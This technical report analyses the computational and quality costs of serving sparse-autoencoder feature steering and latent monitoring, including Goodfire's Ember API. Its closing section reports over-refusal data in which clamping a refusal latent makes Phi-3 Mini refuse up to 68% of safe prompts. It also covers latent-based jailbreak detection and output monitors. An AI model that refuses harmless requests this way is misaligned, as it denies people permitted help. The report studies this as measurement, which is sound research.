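Speculative decoding stays correct under steering as long as the edit covers every row of the checking pass. The output then follows the steered model's probabilities, even if the draft model is not steered. But steering can slow decoding by lowering the acceptance rate. Averaged over the draft model's proposals, this rate is the sum of min(p, q) over all possible tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each token. If both models give three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rate is 1. If steering changes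 the large model's probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the rate falls to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.

Even a moderate fall can cost much more than the edit itself. If each of K proposed tokens has the same chance a of acceptance, one check yields on average

(1 − a^(K+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens, including the one that the large model supplies. With four proposals, a fall in a from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces this from 3.4 tokens to 2.3, or by 31%. A gentle edit that rarely changes the next word would have little effect, while one that changes the language of the answer could make most proposals useless.

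The operator can't just add the same vector to the draft model, which usually has a different d and different internal directions. Training a draft model on steered answers could restore the acceptance rate, but the operator would have to do this for each popular setting. A draft model that takes the large model's activations as input might adapt without retraining, and vLLM already has the code to pass them along. But those activations would have to come from a layer after the edit, and even then they might differ from anything in the draft model's training data.

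Conditional edits need extra bookkeeping because the large model processes proposed tokens before the server accepts or rejects them. Vitenko's method starts steering the 1.7B model only after 256 generated tokens, so counting rejected tokens would start the steering too early. If a latent becomes active on a rejected token and switches on an edit for the rest of the answer, the server has to switch it off again.

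There is very little evidence on how large the slowdown is in practice. *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding* (2025) steers the draft model to agree better with an unsteered large model, and describes interpretable steering, including work with SAE features, as "largely unexplored" in this setting. A personal blog post, *Autoresearch*, gives what appear to be acceptance rates. These changed by only a few percentage points under steering, rising for structured text and falling for prose. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Blum and colleagues report a test with speculative decoding, so a provider that relies on it would have to measure acceptance for each latent and strength it plans to offer.

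## Reading latent activations from a running server

To show latents to a user or a monitoring program, the server must move values off the GPU, which a steering edit does not require. This can slow the server if the reading code interrupts the model's forward pass or if the exported data exceeds the bandwidth of the connection to the CPU. In the measurements below, interruptions usually cause the larger slowdown.

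### Why a Python hook is slow

A forward pass consists of many small GPU programs called kernels, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalisation. Without CUDA graphs, the CPU launches each kernel separately. In the generation phase, many kernels finish so quickly that the GPU has to wait for the next launch. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a CUDA graph avoids this wait because the engine records the sequence of kernels once, including the memory addresses they use, and then replays the sequence with a single launch.

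A recorded graph works only for a fixed batch size, so engines record several graphs and pad smaller batches to fit. A step with 31 tokens can use the graph for 32, with one row of padding. This suits the generation phase, when each request normally contributes one token, but prompts vary much more in length. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* documentation, the engine by default uses a full graph for steps that only generate. For steps that include prompt tokens, it uses a series of smaller graphs and runs attention outside them.

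*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured the benefit of CUDA graphs by switching them on and off for Qwen2.5-7B, with one request and a context of 2,048 tokens. On an H100, graphs cut 3.05 ms from each step, which made generation 1.26 times as fast. On the slower L4, they made it only 1.03 times as fast, because the L4 takes so long to read the weights that the CPU can launch kernels quickly enough to keep up. Giving up CUDA graphs therefore slows generation more on faster GPUs.

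Ordinary Python code does not run during a CUDA graph replay, according to LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026). When a Python hook runs during recording, only the GPU operations it launches become part of the graph. If the hook looked up a customer's steering strength in a Python dictionary, every replay would use the strength it found during recording. If it added each step's activations to a Python list, the list would stop growing during replays.

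To run the hook at every step, an operator can start vLLM in eager mode, in which the CPU launches every kernel. According to vLLM's debugging guide, this also turns off torch.compile, a compiler that speeds up the model partly by merging small operations. Most of the slowdown comes from losing CUDA graphs and torch.compile, not from the hook itself. At full bandwidth, an H100 could read the 77 KB of encoder rows for 15 of Gemma 3 4B's latents in about 20 nanoseconds, while CUDA graphs saved 3 milliseconds in the Qwen2.5-7B test.

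Blum and colleagues measured NNsight and TransformerLens, two research tools that always run models in eager mode. Steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the average time between tokens by 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% in OrigaMI. Eager mode may not explain the whole gap, since TransformerLens also replaces the model with its own implementation.

An engine can also split the graph as a compromise. In SGLang, an engineer can mark a function as a break. The engine replays one graph up to that point, runs the function as normal Python, copies its output to the address that the next graph reads from, and continues. When LMSYS tested this on prompt processing with gpt-oss-120b, split graphs were 1.70 times as fast as eager mode, and a full graph was 1.93 times as fast. But splitting can slow generation substantially. Blum and colleagues found that the average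 time between tokens rose by up to 68% when EasySteer had to split vLLM's graph to apply an edit.

### Recording the capture inside the graph

A reader written as a GPU operation can run without a break in the graph. *Language Model Security Modules* describes a system that installs such a reader before vLLM records its graphs. At the chosen layer, the reader copies the whole batch's activations into a buffer at a fixed address. vLLM records this copy like any other kernel, so every replay fills the buffer with new activations. After the forward pass, more GPU code computes the selected latents and checks them against the operator's rules before the server picks the next token. The CPU writes its logs once the next forward pass is under way, so the GPU doesn't have to wait.

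If the capture operation stopped running, the buffer would still hold activations from an earlier step, and the latents computed from them would look normal. To catch this, the operation also writes the current step number into a second buffer. If the number is wrong, the system refuses the affected requests. The system also includes the capture settings in the key under which vLLM stores compiled models, because otherwise vLLM might load a stored version that lacks the capture.

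Because rows move between steps, the system stores each request's latents and decisions under the request's ID and starts every new request with an empty record. In a test that used the row number instead and did not clear the record for each new request, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed. In 878 of those cases, the server released an answer when it should have refused. The same mistake in a tool that only displays latents could show one customer the latents from another's conversation.

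IBM's vLLM Hook plug-in has moved to the same approach. Version 0 relied on Python hooks. Version 1, which Ko and colleagues described in November 2026, by default allocates fixed buffers and records its capture and steering operations in vLLM's CUDA graphs. It still supports Python hooks, but only in eager mode. Ko and colleagues say the effect on generation speed is small but give no figure.

Published measurements of version 0's overhead differ widely. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports that a run of an 8-billion-parameter model took 1.072 seconds with an attack detector that reads the model's attention data and 1.060 seconds without it, an increase of about 1%. Steering Phi-3 Mini increased the time from 2.672 to 2.712 seconds, or 1.5%. But when Yu and colleagues tested version 0 on a server receiving one request per second, the median time to first token was 10 to 15 times as long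 as with plain vLLM, and the time per output token was 5 to 8 times as long.

Much of this difference comes from how much data each test captured. Yu and colleagues exported the activations of every layer, and the GPU had to wait for each copy to finish. According to the code repository for IBM's *vLLM.hook*, capturing only the last token's activation is much faster and takes the same time however long the prompt is. The baselines may also differ. Yu and colleagues' unmodified vLLM used CUDA graphs, while Ko and Chen don't state whether theirs did. If it didn't, their 1% figure leaves out the slowdown from giving up the graphs.

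### The cost of reading 15 latents

*Language Model Security Modules* includes the most direct measurement of the overhead of reading a few SAE latents on a server. One policy reads 15 of the 262,144 latents in a Gemma Scope 2 SAE at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Another reads 15 of the 163,840 latents in a transcoder at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B.

The experiment compared each policy with unmodified vLLM running the same model on an H100. Requests ran in batches of 1, 32 and 128, and each generated exactly 256 tokens with greedy decoding. The system evaluated its rules but did not act on them, so every run did the same amount of generation. Each result is the median of ten runs, split into two rounds with the order of the configurations alternated.

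The experiment also timed policies based on probes, which are small linear classifiers that researchers train on labelled activations.

| What the server ran | Model | Share of native throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 15 SAE latents, computed on the GPU | Gemma 3 4B | at least 96.4% |
| 15 transcoder latents, computed on the GPU | Qwen3-4B | at least 96.4% |
| The same SAE latents, evaluated on the CPU side, batch of 128 | Gemma 3 4B | 17% |
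| The same transcoder latents, evaluated on the CPU side, batch of 128 | Qwen3-4B | 22% |
| Probe policy through a Python hook | Qwen3-4B | 35–49% |
| Probe policy with synthetic parameters, on the GPU, batch of 32 | Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B | 98.6–99.4% |

Evaluating latents on the CPU is slow for two reasons. First, vLLM has to turn off several optimisations, including asynchronous scheduling, in which the CPU plans the next step while the GPU is still busy. This alone reduced throughput on Qwen3-4B by 15 to 19%. Second, the CPU and GPU have to synchronise for every latent value that a rule uses, which accounts for the rest of the loss. With 15 latents and 128 requests, there are 1,920 values per step. At 16 bits each, they total less than 4 KB, so code that copied them all at once would need to synchronise only once. The 17% and 22% figures therefore apply to this particular implementation,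 and a better CPU version could be much faster.

This system's GPU code handles only activation functions that treat each latent separately, so a TopK SAE would run on the slow CPU path unless the operator first replaced TopK with a fixed threshold.

The relative slowdown is smaller on larger models because the policy does nearly the same work per step while the model does more. The probes on the three larger models had made-up parameters, but this should hardly affect their speed. On Qwen3-4B, throughput with made-up probes was within 0.1 percentage points of throughput with trained ones. Reading 15 SAE latents on a larger model would probably slow generation about as much as the probes did, since each latent, like each probe, requires multiplying the activation by a single vector.

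The system reads latents but does not steer the model. Its rules only allow it to refuse a request or stop an answer, so Blum and colleagues' steering tests are a better guide to the overhead of adding an edit inside the graph.

Some of the experiment's conditions favour the system, which doesn't support speculative decoding or models split across several GPUs. The results therefore don't cover a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B on eight H100s. Throughput barely drops, but users wait longer to see any text, because the system withholds the whole answer until generation ends so that a late refusal can still discard all of it. A service that only displays latents can send each token immediately.

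Prefix caching also limits what a server can read, because the engine computes no activations for the cached part of a prompt. The system therefore reads the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes. To show active latents throughout a prompt, a service would have to store them alongside the cached keys and values or process the prompt again.

The values can also vary slightly between runs, because a GPU may round differently depending on which other requests share the batch. *Language Model Security Modules* submitted every test prompt twice. Under the probe policies, the two copies received different decisions in 0.8 to 6.3% of pairs. A latent close to its threshold could likewise appear active in one run and inactive in another. vLLM has a mode that removes this effect, but it lowers throughput and was not available for Gemma 3 4B.

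### Reading every latent

A service that lists the most active latents needs the full encoder, which OrigaMI runs inside vLLM's CUDA graphs. OrigaMI keeps most of the data on the GPU and copies off only small results, such as the indices of the active latents. It does this between steps, when the CPU and GPU already synchronise for scheduling. The main overheads are therefore the encoder's arithmetic and memory.

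An operator who reads latent activations only occasionally can switch the SAE off the rest of the time. In one test, Blum and colleagues attached five SAEs to Llama 3.1 70B on four A100s, using 11.5 GB on each GPU. Disabling the SAEs' kernels increased request throughput by 12%. Returning their memory to the KV cache added another 20%, because the server could then process about 50 requests at once instead of 35. Keeping an unused SAE in memory can therefore reduce throughput more than running its kernels does.

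Without such a switch, the operator would have to restart vLLM to remove an SAE from its recorded graphs. Restarting took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for larger ones, and recording the graphs took about 70% of the restart time. OrigaMI disables the kernels in microseconds. Turning the SAEs back on interrupted 15 requests because the requests' cache occupied memory that the SAEs needed.

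### Exporting raw activations

An operator can export raw activations and encode them elsewhere instead of running the encoder on the serving GPU. Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib for this kind of export. Like the capture operation described above, it copies activations inside the CUDA graph. It writes the copies to a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that it reuses from the start each time it reaches the end. A separate CPU thread empties the buffer while the model keeps running, then adds request IDs and other labels.

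Yu and colleagues measured the buffer's effect on Qwen3-1.7B. Capturing activations slowed a generation step by 5% with the buffer and by 64% without it, when DMI-Lib had to use Python callbacks instead. Almost 95% of the larger slowdown came from the model running more slowly, and about 5% from moving the data.

vLLM-Lens, by contrast, installs PyTorch hooks and moves the activations to CPU memory, where it compresses them. Its developers report that it ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM. That figure isn't directly comparable with those for DMI-Lib, because the tests differed in model, workload and data captured.

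| Test | Engine and model | Data captured | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib, offline | Hugging Face; Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B | One activation per layer, plus two outputs | 1.0–3.3% |
| DMI-Lib, offline | The same | Seven tensors per layer | 0.4–6.8% |
| DMI-Lib, online | vLLM; Qwen3 and Llama models | One activation per layer | About 6% at moderate load |
| vLLM-Lens, 1,000 completions | vLLM; OPT-30B | Residual stream at one layer, every token | About 20% |

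In the online test, DMI-Lib exported far more data per token than vLLM-Lens did. One activation from each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers comes to 256 KiB, while one layer of OPT-30B produces 14 KiB. The amount of data therefore can't explain vLLM-Lens's larger slowdown. The hooks and the test load are more likely causes, since the vLLM-Lens test ran as many requests at once as vLLM could handle. DMI-Lib's 6% slowdown was measured on a server with spare capacity. Its offline figures also use Hugging Face as the baseline, which is slower than vLLM, so the same delay would be a smaller percentage.

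vLLM has its own way of exporting activations, which vLLM developed mainly for speculative decoding. IBM's repository notes that it requires loading a draft model, which leaves less memory for the KV cache. In ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's own developers, vLLM's method slowed prefill by 20 to 42%, depending on batch size. DMI-Lib slowed it by 2 to 14% while capturing many more kinds of data.

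DMI-Lib also slows down badly when the model produces data faster than the connection to the CPU can carry it. In a prefill-only test, Yu and colleagues captured 325 tensors, including attention patterns, which grow with the square of the prompt's length. Processing took about seven to eight times as long as without capture. A larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. Skipping capture for some requests reduced the added time from 692% to 56%, so operators who can accept gaps in the record can keep the server usable.

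### When to encode before exporting

For Llama 3.3 70B, with d = 8,192, the amount of data per token depends heavily on what the server exports.

| Data exported per token | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation from one layer | 8,192 × 2 bytes | 16 KB |
| All latents, including zeros | 65,536 × 2 bytes | 131 KB |
| 121 active latents with indices, 32-bit numbers | 121 × (4 + 4) bytes | 968 bytes |
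| 121 active latents with indices, 16-bit numbers | 121 × (2 + 2) bytes | 484 bytes |
| 15 chosen latents | 15 × 2 bytes | 30 bytes |

Encoding reduces the data only if the server drops the zeros before exporting, because the full list of latents is eight times as large as the raw activation. Inside a CUDA graph, the output buffer also needs a fixed size, although the number of active latents varies by token. A buffer for 256 latents at 4 bytes each would take 1 KB per token and might still be too small for some tokens. A TopK SAE avoids this problem because it never has more than k active latents.

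Exporting even the raw activations from one layer uses little PCIe bandwidth. An H100's PCIe connection to the CPU can carry about 64 GB per second in each direction. At the hardware's theoretical limit, eight H100s running Llama 3.3 70B could process about 57,000 prompt tokens per second, which would produce 0.93 GB of raw activations per second from that layer, less than 2% of one GPU's PCIe bandwidth. Exporting all 80 layers would produce 74 GB per second, more than one connection can carry, so the GPUs would have to share the transfer.

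Encoding to save PCIe bandwidth can take more time than it saves. On one H100, the two times per prompt token are

encoding: 2dm / (990 × 10¹²) seconds

sending the raw activation: 2d / (64 × 10⁹) seconds

Dividing encoding time by sending time cancels d and leaves m / 15,500, so encoding takes longer than sending for any SAE with more than about 15,500 latents. With 65,536 latents, it takes 4.2 times as long. The ratio is the same for eight GPUs if they share both jobs equally. Sending can also overlap with the model's own work, while encoding competes with prefill for the GPU's arithmetic units. If the connection has spare bandwidth, a server that needs every latent at one layer does less work by exporting the raw activation.

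Encoding on the server before export is worthwhile if the operator needs only a few latents. The 15 encoder rows for Llama would take up 240 KiB and shrink the exported data from 16 KB to 30 bytes. Encoding on the server is also necessary if it has to act on a latent within the same forward pass, as in conditional steering, because a round trip to another machine would take too long.

Storage and network limits can also justify running the full encoder. A service that processes a billion tokens a day would have to store 16 TB of raw activations, compared with about 1 TB if it stored the active latents as 32-bit numbers. The raw activations from one busy eight-GPU server processing 57,000 tokens per second would use about three-quarters of a 10-gigabit-per-second network link. With a faster link, the operator could leave the encoding to a separate GPU. The encoding would take about 6% of an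 H100's peak arithmetic rate, so one extra GPU could in principle handle several such servers.

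## Goodfire's hosted feature-steering service, 2024 to 2026

Goodfire's service let many customers read and steer latents through one API, on models that Goodfire hosted. The company published its documentation and client code but not its server code, so outsiders can see what a customer's program sent and received but can only infer what the server computed.

### From preview to deprecation

The service began on 25 September 2024 as a chat interface for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an SAE attached. It showed users which latents had most influenced a given token of the answer and let them change those latents. To rank the latents, the server subtracted the mean of all the logits from the token's logit (the model's raw score for it) and computed the gradient of the result with respect to every latent at every position. It then summed each latent's gradients over the positions. This requires a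 backward pass through the model, so ranking the latents probably took much more computation than steering with them.

By November 2024, developers could call the service from Python. More than 200 researchers used it at a hackathon that month, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. On 23 December, Goodfire launched the API as Ember, with support for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among its users. On 10 January 2025, Goodfire released the weights of the SAEs for both models, which let anyone with enough GPUs steer the same latents without the API.

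In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its older posts: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." The notice gives no reason. By July 2026, the company was promoting Silico, a platform for building models and finding undesired behaviour in them, on its website.

### What each function had to compute

Ember's documentation calls latents "features". The table lists what Goodfire documented about each function and the least computation that could produce the same result. The last column is inferred, and Ember's servers may have done more computation. The inference assumes that Ember's SAEs used ReLU, as the preview's did, which would let a server compute each latent separately. Goodfire described its training method for the 70B model as broadly the same.

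| Function | Documented behaviour | Least computation needed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Set a feature, "nudge" mode | Adds to the latent's value | One decoder column per latent |
| Set a feature, "pin" mode | Holds the latent at a fixed value | One encoder row and one decoder column per latent |
| Conditional steering | Applies edits when other latents meet a condition | One encoder row per latent in the condition, plus the edit |
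| Conditional abort | Stops the answer when latents meet a condition | One encoder row per latent in the condition |
| List active features | Returns values for all latents, or for chosen ones | Full encoder, or chosen rows, on every token |
| Contrastive search | Finds latents that differ between two sets of conversations | Full encoder on both sets |
| Feature search | Compares a description with the latents' labels | No pass through the Llama model |
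| Auto Steer | Turns a description into a set of edits | Text generation and full encoder passes, before serving |
| Feature-based classifier | Predicts a category from latent values | Full encoder for selecting latents, then a few rows |

Goodfire described nudging in two incompatible ways. In a November 2024 tutorial, it wrote that a nudge biases a latent's activation by a specified amount, which is a constant edit and doesn't need the encoder. Another tutorial from the same period, *Advanced Functionality*, describes a nudge as "amplifying its activation where it's already present", which would require the latent's natural value. The evidence favours the constant edit. In Goodfire's published client code, a nudge adds its value to the latent. In a tutorial example, nudging a pirate latent by 0.6 made the model answer "Hello. How are you?" in pirate speech. Multiplying a latent that was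 inactive on that greeting would have left it at zero.

The client code also shows that, for each edit, a customer's program sent the server the latent's index in the SAE, its label, the mode, the value and the latent's maximum activation strength. Goodfire's documentation of model variants gives −1 to 1 as the typical range of values, but the activation of a latent for Spanish greetings reached 3.9 on one token in the November tutorial. The server therefore probably multiplied each value by the latent's maximum, as the preview had scaled its edits.

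A customer's "variant" of Llama was only this list of edits, which the program could send with each request, so Goodfire did not need to keep a separate copy of the model for each customer. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, from November 2024, proposed serving ten customer segments with different steering settings instead of ten prompts. That would save the prompt tokens that describe each style, but steering the rest of the prompt would prevent the segments from sharing its KV cache.

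Conditional steering requires the server to store state for each request. In the tutorial's example, the model talks like a pirate if a whale latent was active anywhere in the prompt or the answer so far. The condition and the edit use the same layer, so a server could check every prompt token there and then steer all of them in a single pass. But if it processed the prompt in chunks and the latent first became active in a later chunk, the earlier chunks would already have gone through the remaining layers unsteered. Goodfire did not document which tokens such an edit covers.

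According to Goodfire's documentation, conditionals also let customers combine conditions, compare two latents, and register their own function to run when a condition held. The documentation doesn't specify where that function ran. If it ran on the customer's machine, each trigger could have delayed the answer by a network round trip.

Stopping and resuming an answer can also take much more computation than checking the stop condition. Contrary Research describes an application that stopped when a latent for Coca-Cola became active, added information about the brand to the system prompt, and resumed from the partial answer. Changing the system prompt invalidates the KV cache after the change, so the server would have to reprocess the conversation from that point.

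Of the service's functions, listing active features most clearly needed the full encoder. Goodfire's *Accessing Features* documents a call that returns a matrix of 64-bit numbers with one row per token and one column per latent. For 1,000 tokens and 65,536 latents, the full matrix is 524 MB, nearly all of it zeros that the server didn't have to send. For this call, the server could also stop running the language model after the layer with the SAE, a little over 60% of the way through either model.

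Auto Steer required the most preparation. According to *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which tested it on Llama, Auto Steer generated examples with and without the requested behaviour, looked for latents that distinguished them, and optimised the values of those latents. It then returned a short list of edits. Running these edits took no more computation per token than running the same edits chosen by hand.

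At launch, Goodfire demonstrated a decision tree that classified the sentiment of financial text. It used three latents from Llama 3.1 8B and reached 75% accuracy. Choosing those three latents required computing the values of many candidates on the training texts, but classifying a new text needs only three encoder rows and the layers up to the SAE. Goodfire wrote that initial tests suggested the approach was faster and cheaper than few-shot prompting and fine-tuning, but gave no timings.

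### One layer and a narrow SAE

Goodfire used one SAE per model, at layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model. For each model, it therefore had to read and edit activations at only one layer and keep only one SAE in memory. Because conditions and edits used the same layer, a condition could also take effect on the token that triggered it. If the condition had used a later layer than the edit, steering could have started only on the next token, unless the server reran part of the model.

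However, one layer may not suit every function. Goodfire found that steering worked best with narrower, sparser SAEs near the middle of the model. It expected classification to benefit from wider SAEs at an early or late layer, depending on the task. Goodfire presented this as its experience and published no comparison of widths, so other providers cannot tell how much a wider SAE would reduce steering quality.

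An SAE's width mainly affects the compute and memory needed for functions that run the full encoder. If Goodfire had added a second SAE for classification to the 70B model, four times as wide as the first, the new encoder alone would have taken up 4.3 GB at 16 bits and added about 3% to the model's arithmetic for every token the SAE processed.

Goodfire suggested that combining crosscoders with Matryoshka SAEs might resolve the conflict. Crosscoders learn latents from several layers at once, and Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller SAEs nested inside a larger one. A crosscoder would need activations from every layer it covers, which would make serving more complex than reading activations at a single point.

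The SAE probably added proportionally more overhead to the smaller model. Goodfire's November tutorial, which used Llama 3 8B, lists latents with indices as high as 65,042. That suggests a width of 65,536, the same as for the 70B model, though the 8B model's d is half as large. Such an SAE would have 537 million weights, or 6.7% as many as the 8B model, compared with 1.5% for the 70B model.

Goodfire also removed latents that it considered harmful. Together with dead latents, which never activate, these made up about 30% of the 8B model's SAE and 3.5% of the 70B model's. The removal does not seem to have saved memory in the 70B release, because its 4.3 GB checkpoint is the size expected for all 65,536 latents. Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* describes a separate filter on users' inputs and the model's outputs, which would have added some computation to requests with or without steering.

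### The claim of no added latency or cost

At Ember's launch, Goodfire described a defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The server would detect a jailbreak pattern in the latents and turn up a refusal latent. Goodfire claimed that this could "drastically increase" robustness "without affecting performance, latency or cost". It tested the steered model on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset of harmful requests, and linked to a notebook with more detail. The announcement itself does not report response times with and without steering, or any test on harmless prompts.

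The arithmetic supports the latency claim, because reading one latent and steering another adds negligible computation. But Blum and colleagues' comparison of steering tools showed that the slowdown depends mainly on how the software applies the edit, and Goodfire did not describe Ember's serving engine in enough detail to estimate Ember's slowdown.

The measured slowdown from steering also depends on the baseline. If Ember sent every request through the same steering code, with an empty list of edits for unsteered ones, turning steering on would add almost no time, though the whole service could still have been slower than an ordinary Llama server. A customer who compared only steered and unsteered requests could have missed this slowdown. The customer would also have had to compare answers of equal length, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer to a jailbreak. Steering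 that made the model refuse more jailbreaks could therefore reduce the average response time even if it slowed every token.

The claim about performance has the least support. Conditional steering should leave most ordinary requests alone, but only if the detection latents rarely activate on them. A harmless question about computer security could trigger the condition and get a refusal, and a test on jailbreak prompts cannot measure how often this happens.

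Goodfire's work on the 70B model shows that steering can also make answers less accurate. Its researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a pirate latent. At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most facts were still correct, apart from the galaxy's size, but at 1 many were wrong. At 1.4 all of them were wrong, but the Claude model that graded the answers still gave a high score because Goodfire had asked it to judge coherence and pirate style, not accuracy. This was unconditional steering with a different latent, so it doesn't refute the jailbreak claim, but it shows that a provider needs to test accuracy separately at the strength it intends to use.

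### Prices and rate limits

For customers, the claim about cost matched Goodfire's price list. Goodfire's *Trial Pricing*, from the closed beta, listed $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B model, counting both input and output. Prices depended on the model's size, with no surcharge listed for steering. For requests that only collected latent values, Goodfire charged only for input tokens, which fits the inference that these requests required prefill but no generation.

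Contrary Research later listed prices of $0.35 and $1.90, about twice the earlier ones. Neither set of prices is enough to determine what steering cost Goodfire, since a provider can charge less than its costs during a trial or include research expenses in a later price.

Contrary Research reports that Goodfire limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens per minute across all of the API's functions. An application whose requests averaged 2,000 tokens could have made 25 requests per minute. At $1.90 per million tokens, an organisation that used its whole allowance would have paid $5.70 an hour. The limit suited experiments and small applications better than a busy chat product, although Goodfire may have offered larger customers other terms.

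Some functions had their own limits: 30 requests per minute for Auto Steer and for AutoConditional, which turns a description into a condition, and 1,000 for feature search and reranking. From these limits, Contrary Research infers "exponentially higher computational costs" for the core interpretability functions. However, the limits differ by a factor of 33, and a company may set them for reasons other than computation. Auto Steer still plausibly needed much more computation than search, because it had to generate and analyse text, whereas search only compared a query with stored labels.

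### Steering Kimi K2 Thinking

In February 2026, the month of the deprecation notice, Goodfire demonstrated steering on a much larger model, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The live demonstration is in Latent Space's podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Ember had edited only one layer, but according to the episode's notes, Goodfire's staff switched a "Gen-Z slang" feature on and off across multiple layers of Kimi K2 without breaking the model's use of tools.

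Goodfire had built the steering code on top of a modified version of SGLang that it used to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. It reports collecting them at 14,000 tokens per second on a server with eight GPUs. Ten such servers could process 3 billion tokens in about six hours, whereas a simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

Like DMI-Lib, the modified server copied activations into reserved GPU memory and used CPU threads to move them out while the model kept running. The threads also sorted the activations by request, compressed them and wrote them to disk at about 150 MB per second per server.

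The figure of 14,000 tokens per second measures only this collection of activations. All the text existed in advance, so the servers ran only prefill. Goodfire therefore left out support for CUDA graphs, which a steered chat would need for fast generation. Goodfire did not describe how it implemented steering or whether it restored CUDA graph support for steering.

Goodfire gives no speed for the unmodified SGLang engine on the same hardware, so even as a measure of collection, the figure does not show how much the extra code slowed the engine. The demonstration shows that an operator can change a latent's strength while a trillion-parameter model is reasoning, but not how many users' requests such a server could steer at once.

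### Neuronpedia's hosted copy

Researchers can still use Goodfire's SAE for the 70B model through Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia announced the hosting in an autumn 2025 newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, and added steering on 22 November. In July 2026, its page for the SAE, *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE*, still offered searches that run the model.

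A batch request could contain at most four prompts of 256 tokens each, or 1,024 tokens in total. Neuronpedia doesn't explain this limit, but the SAE's temporary memory is unlikely to be the reason, since all 65,536 latents for 1,024 tokens take only 134 MB at 16 bits. The limit suits short research prompts, but a company that wanted to steer long customer conversations with this SAE would have to run the 70B model itself.

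## Whether feature steering is affordable in production

A well-built steering edit slows a server by a few percent, but a provider also pays for unusable answers. Whether steering is affordable therefore depends on the cost per acceptable answer, which includes lost quality, retries, and the work of finding latents and steering strengths that have the intended effect.

### Cost per acceptable answer

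Suppose that generating an answer costs c, checking it costs v, and a fraction p of answers are acceptable. A provider that retries until an answer passes needs 1/p attempts on average, if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Choosing the edit costs a further F, which the provider can spread over the N acceptable answers it delivers with that edit:

cost per acceptable answer = (c + v)/p + F/N

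Quality usually affects this price more than speed does. If steering slows generation by 3%, the price rises by at most 3%, but if it lowers p from 0.9 to 0.8, the first term rises by 12.5%.

The formula overstates how much retries help, because some prompts fail almost every time with a given edit. Retrying also requires a check that catches bad answers, and the provider cannot take back text that a user has already read.

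Steering a model towards one behaviour can also damage others that the operator never thought to test. *SteeringSafety* (2025) provides a framework for measuring these side effects across several areas of safety. If "acceptable" covers only the steered behaviour, p will look too high.

### How steering affects answers

The most direct evidence about Ember comes from a test of Auto Steer, its function that turns a description into a set of latent edits. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested it on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. For 14 behaviours, such as humour, empathy or concision, they compared Auto Steer, a plain instruction, both together, and neither. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

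| | No request | Instruction | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

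Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than an instruction did, but fewer correct answers. A provider that accepted only correct answers would need 18% more attempts per accepted answer with Auto Steer than with the instruction on the 70B model, and 43% more on the 8B model, even if steering took no computing time.

The losses varied widely between behaviours. Steering the 8B model towards styles that suit exam answers, such as being concise or diplomatic, reduced its accuracy relatively little. Steering it towards an educational style reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of the measured loss comes from formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag. They also used the strengths that Auto Steer chose, and weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less. But the plain instruction,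 tested on the same questions and scored the same way, did not reduce accuracy.

*Mind the Coherence Gap* tested Auto Steer on a smaller scale, using 10 steering goals and 30 prompts on an 8B and a 70B Llama model. It also found that steering reduced coherence, by about 0.6 points. Unlike Sprejer and colleagues, it found that Auto Steer produced less of the target behaviour than an instruction did, so the results conflict on whether steering gives stronger control than an instruction.

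Refusal is a more natural use for steering, since a provider might accept some loss of quality for more safety. O'Brien and colleagues looked for a refusal latent in an SAE with 24,576 latents at the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini. They compared clamping that latent to using a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding.

| | Unmodified | System prompt | Latent clamped to 10 | Latent clamped to 12 |
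|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded, Crescendo | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
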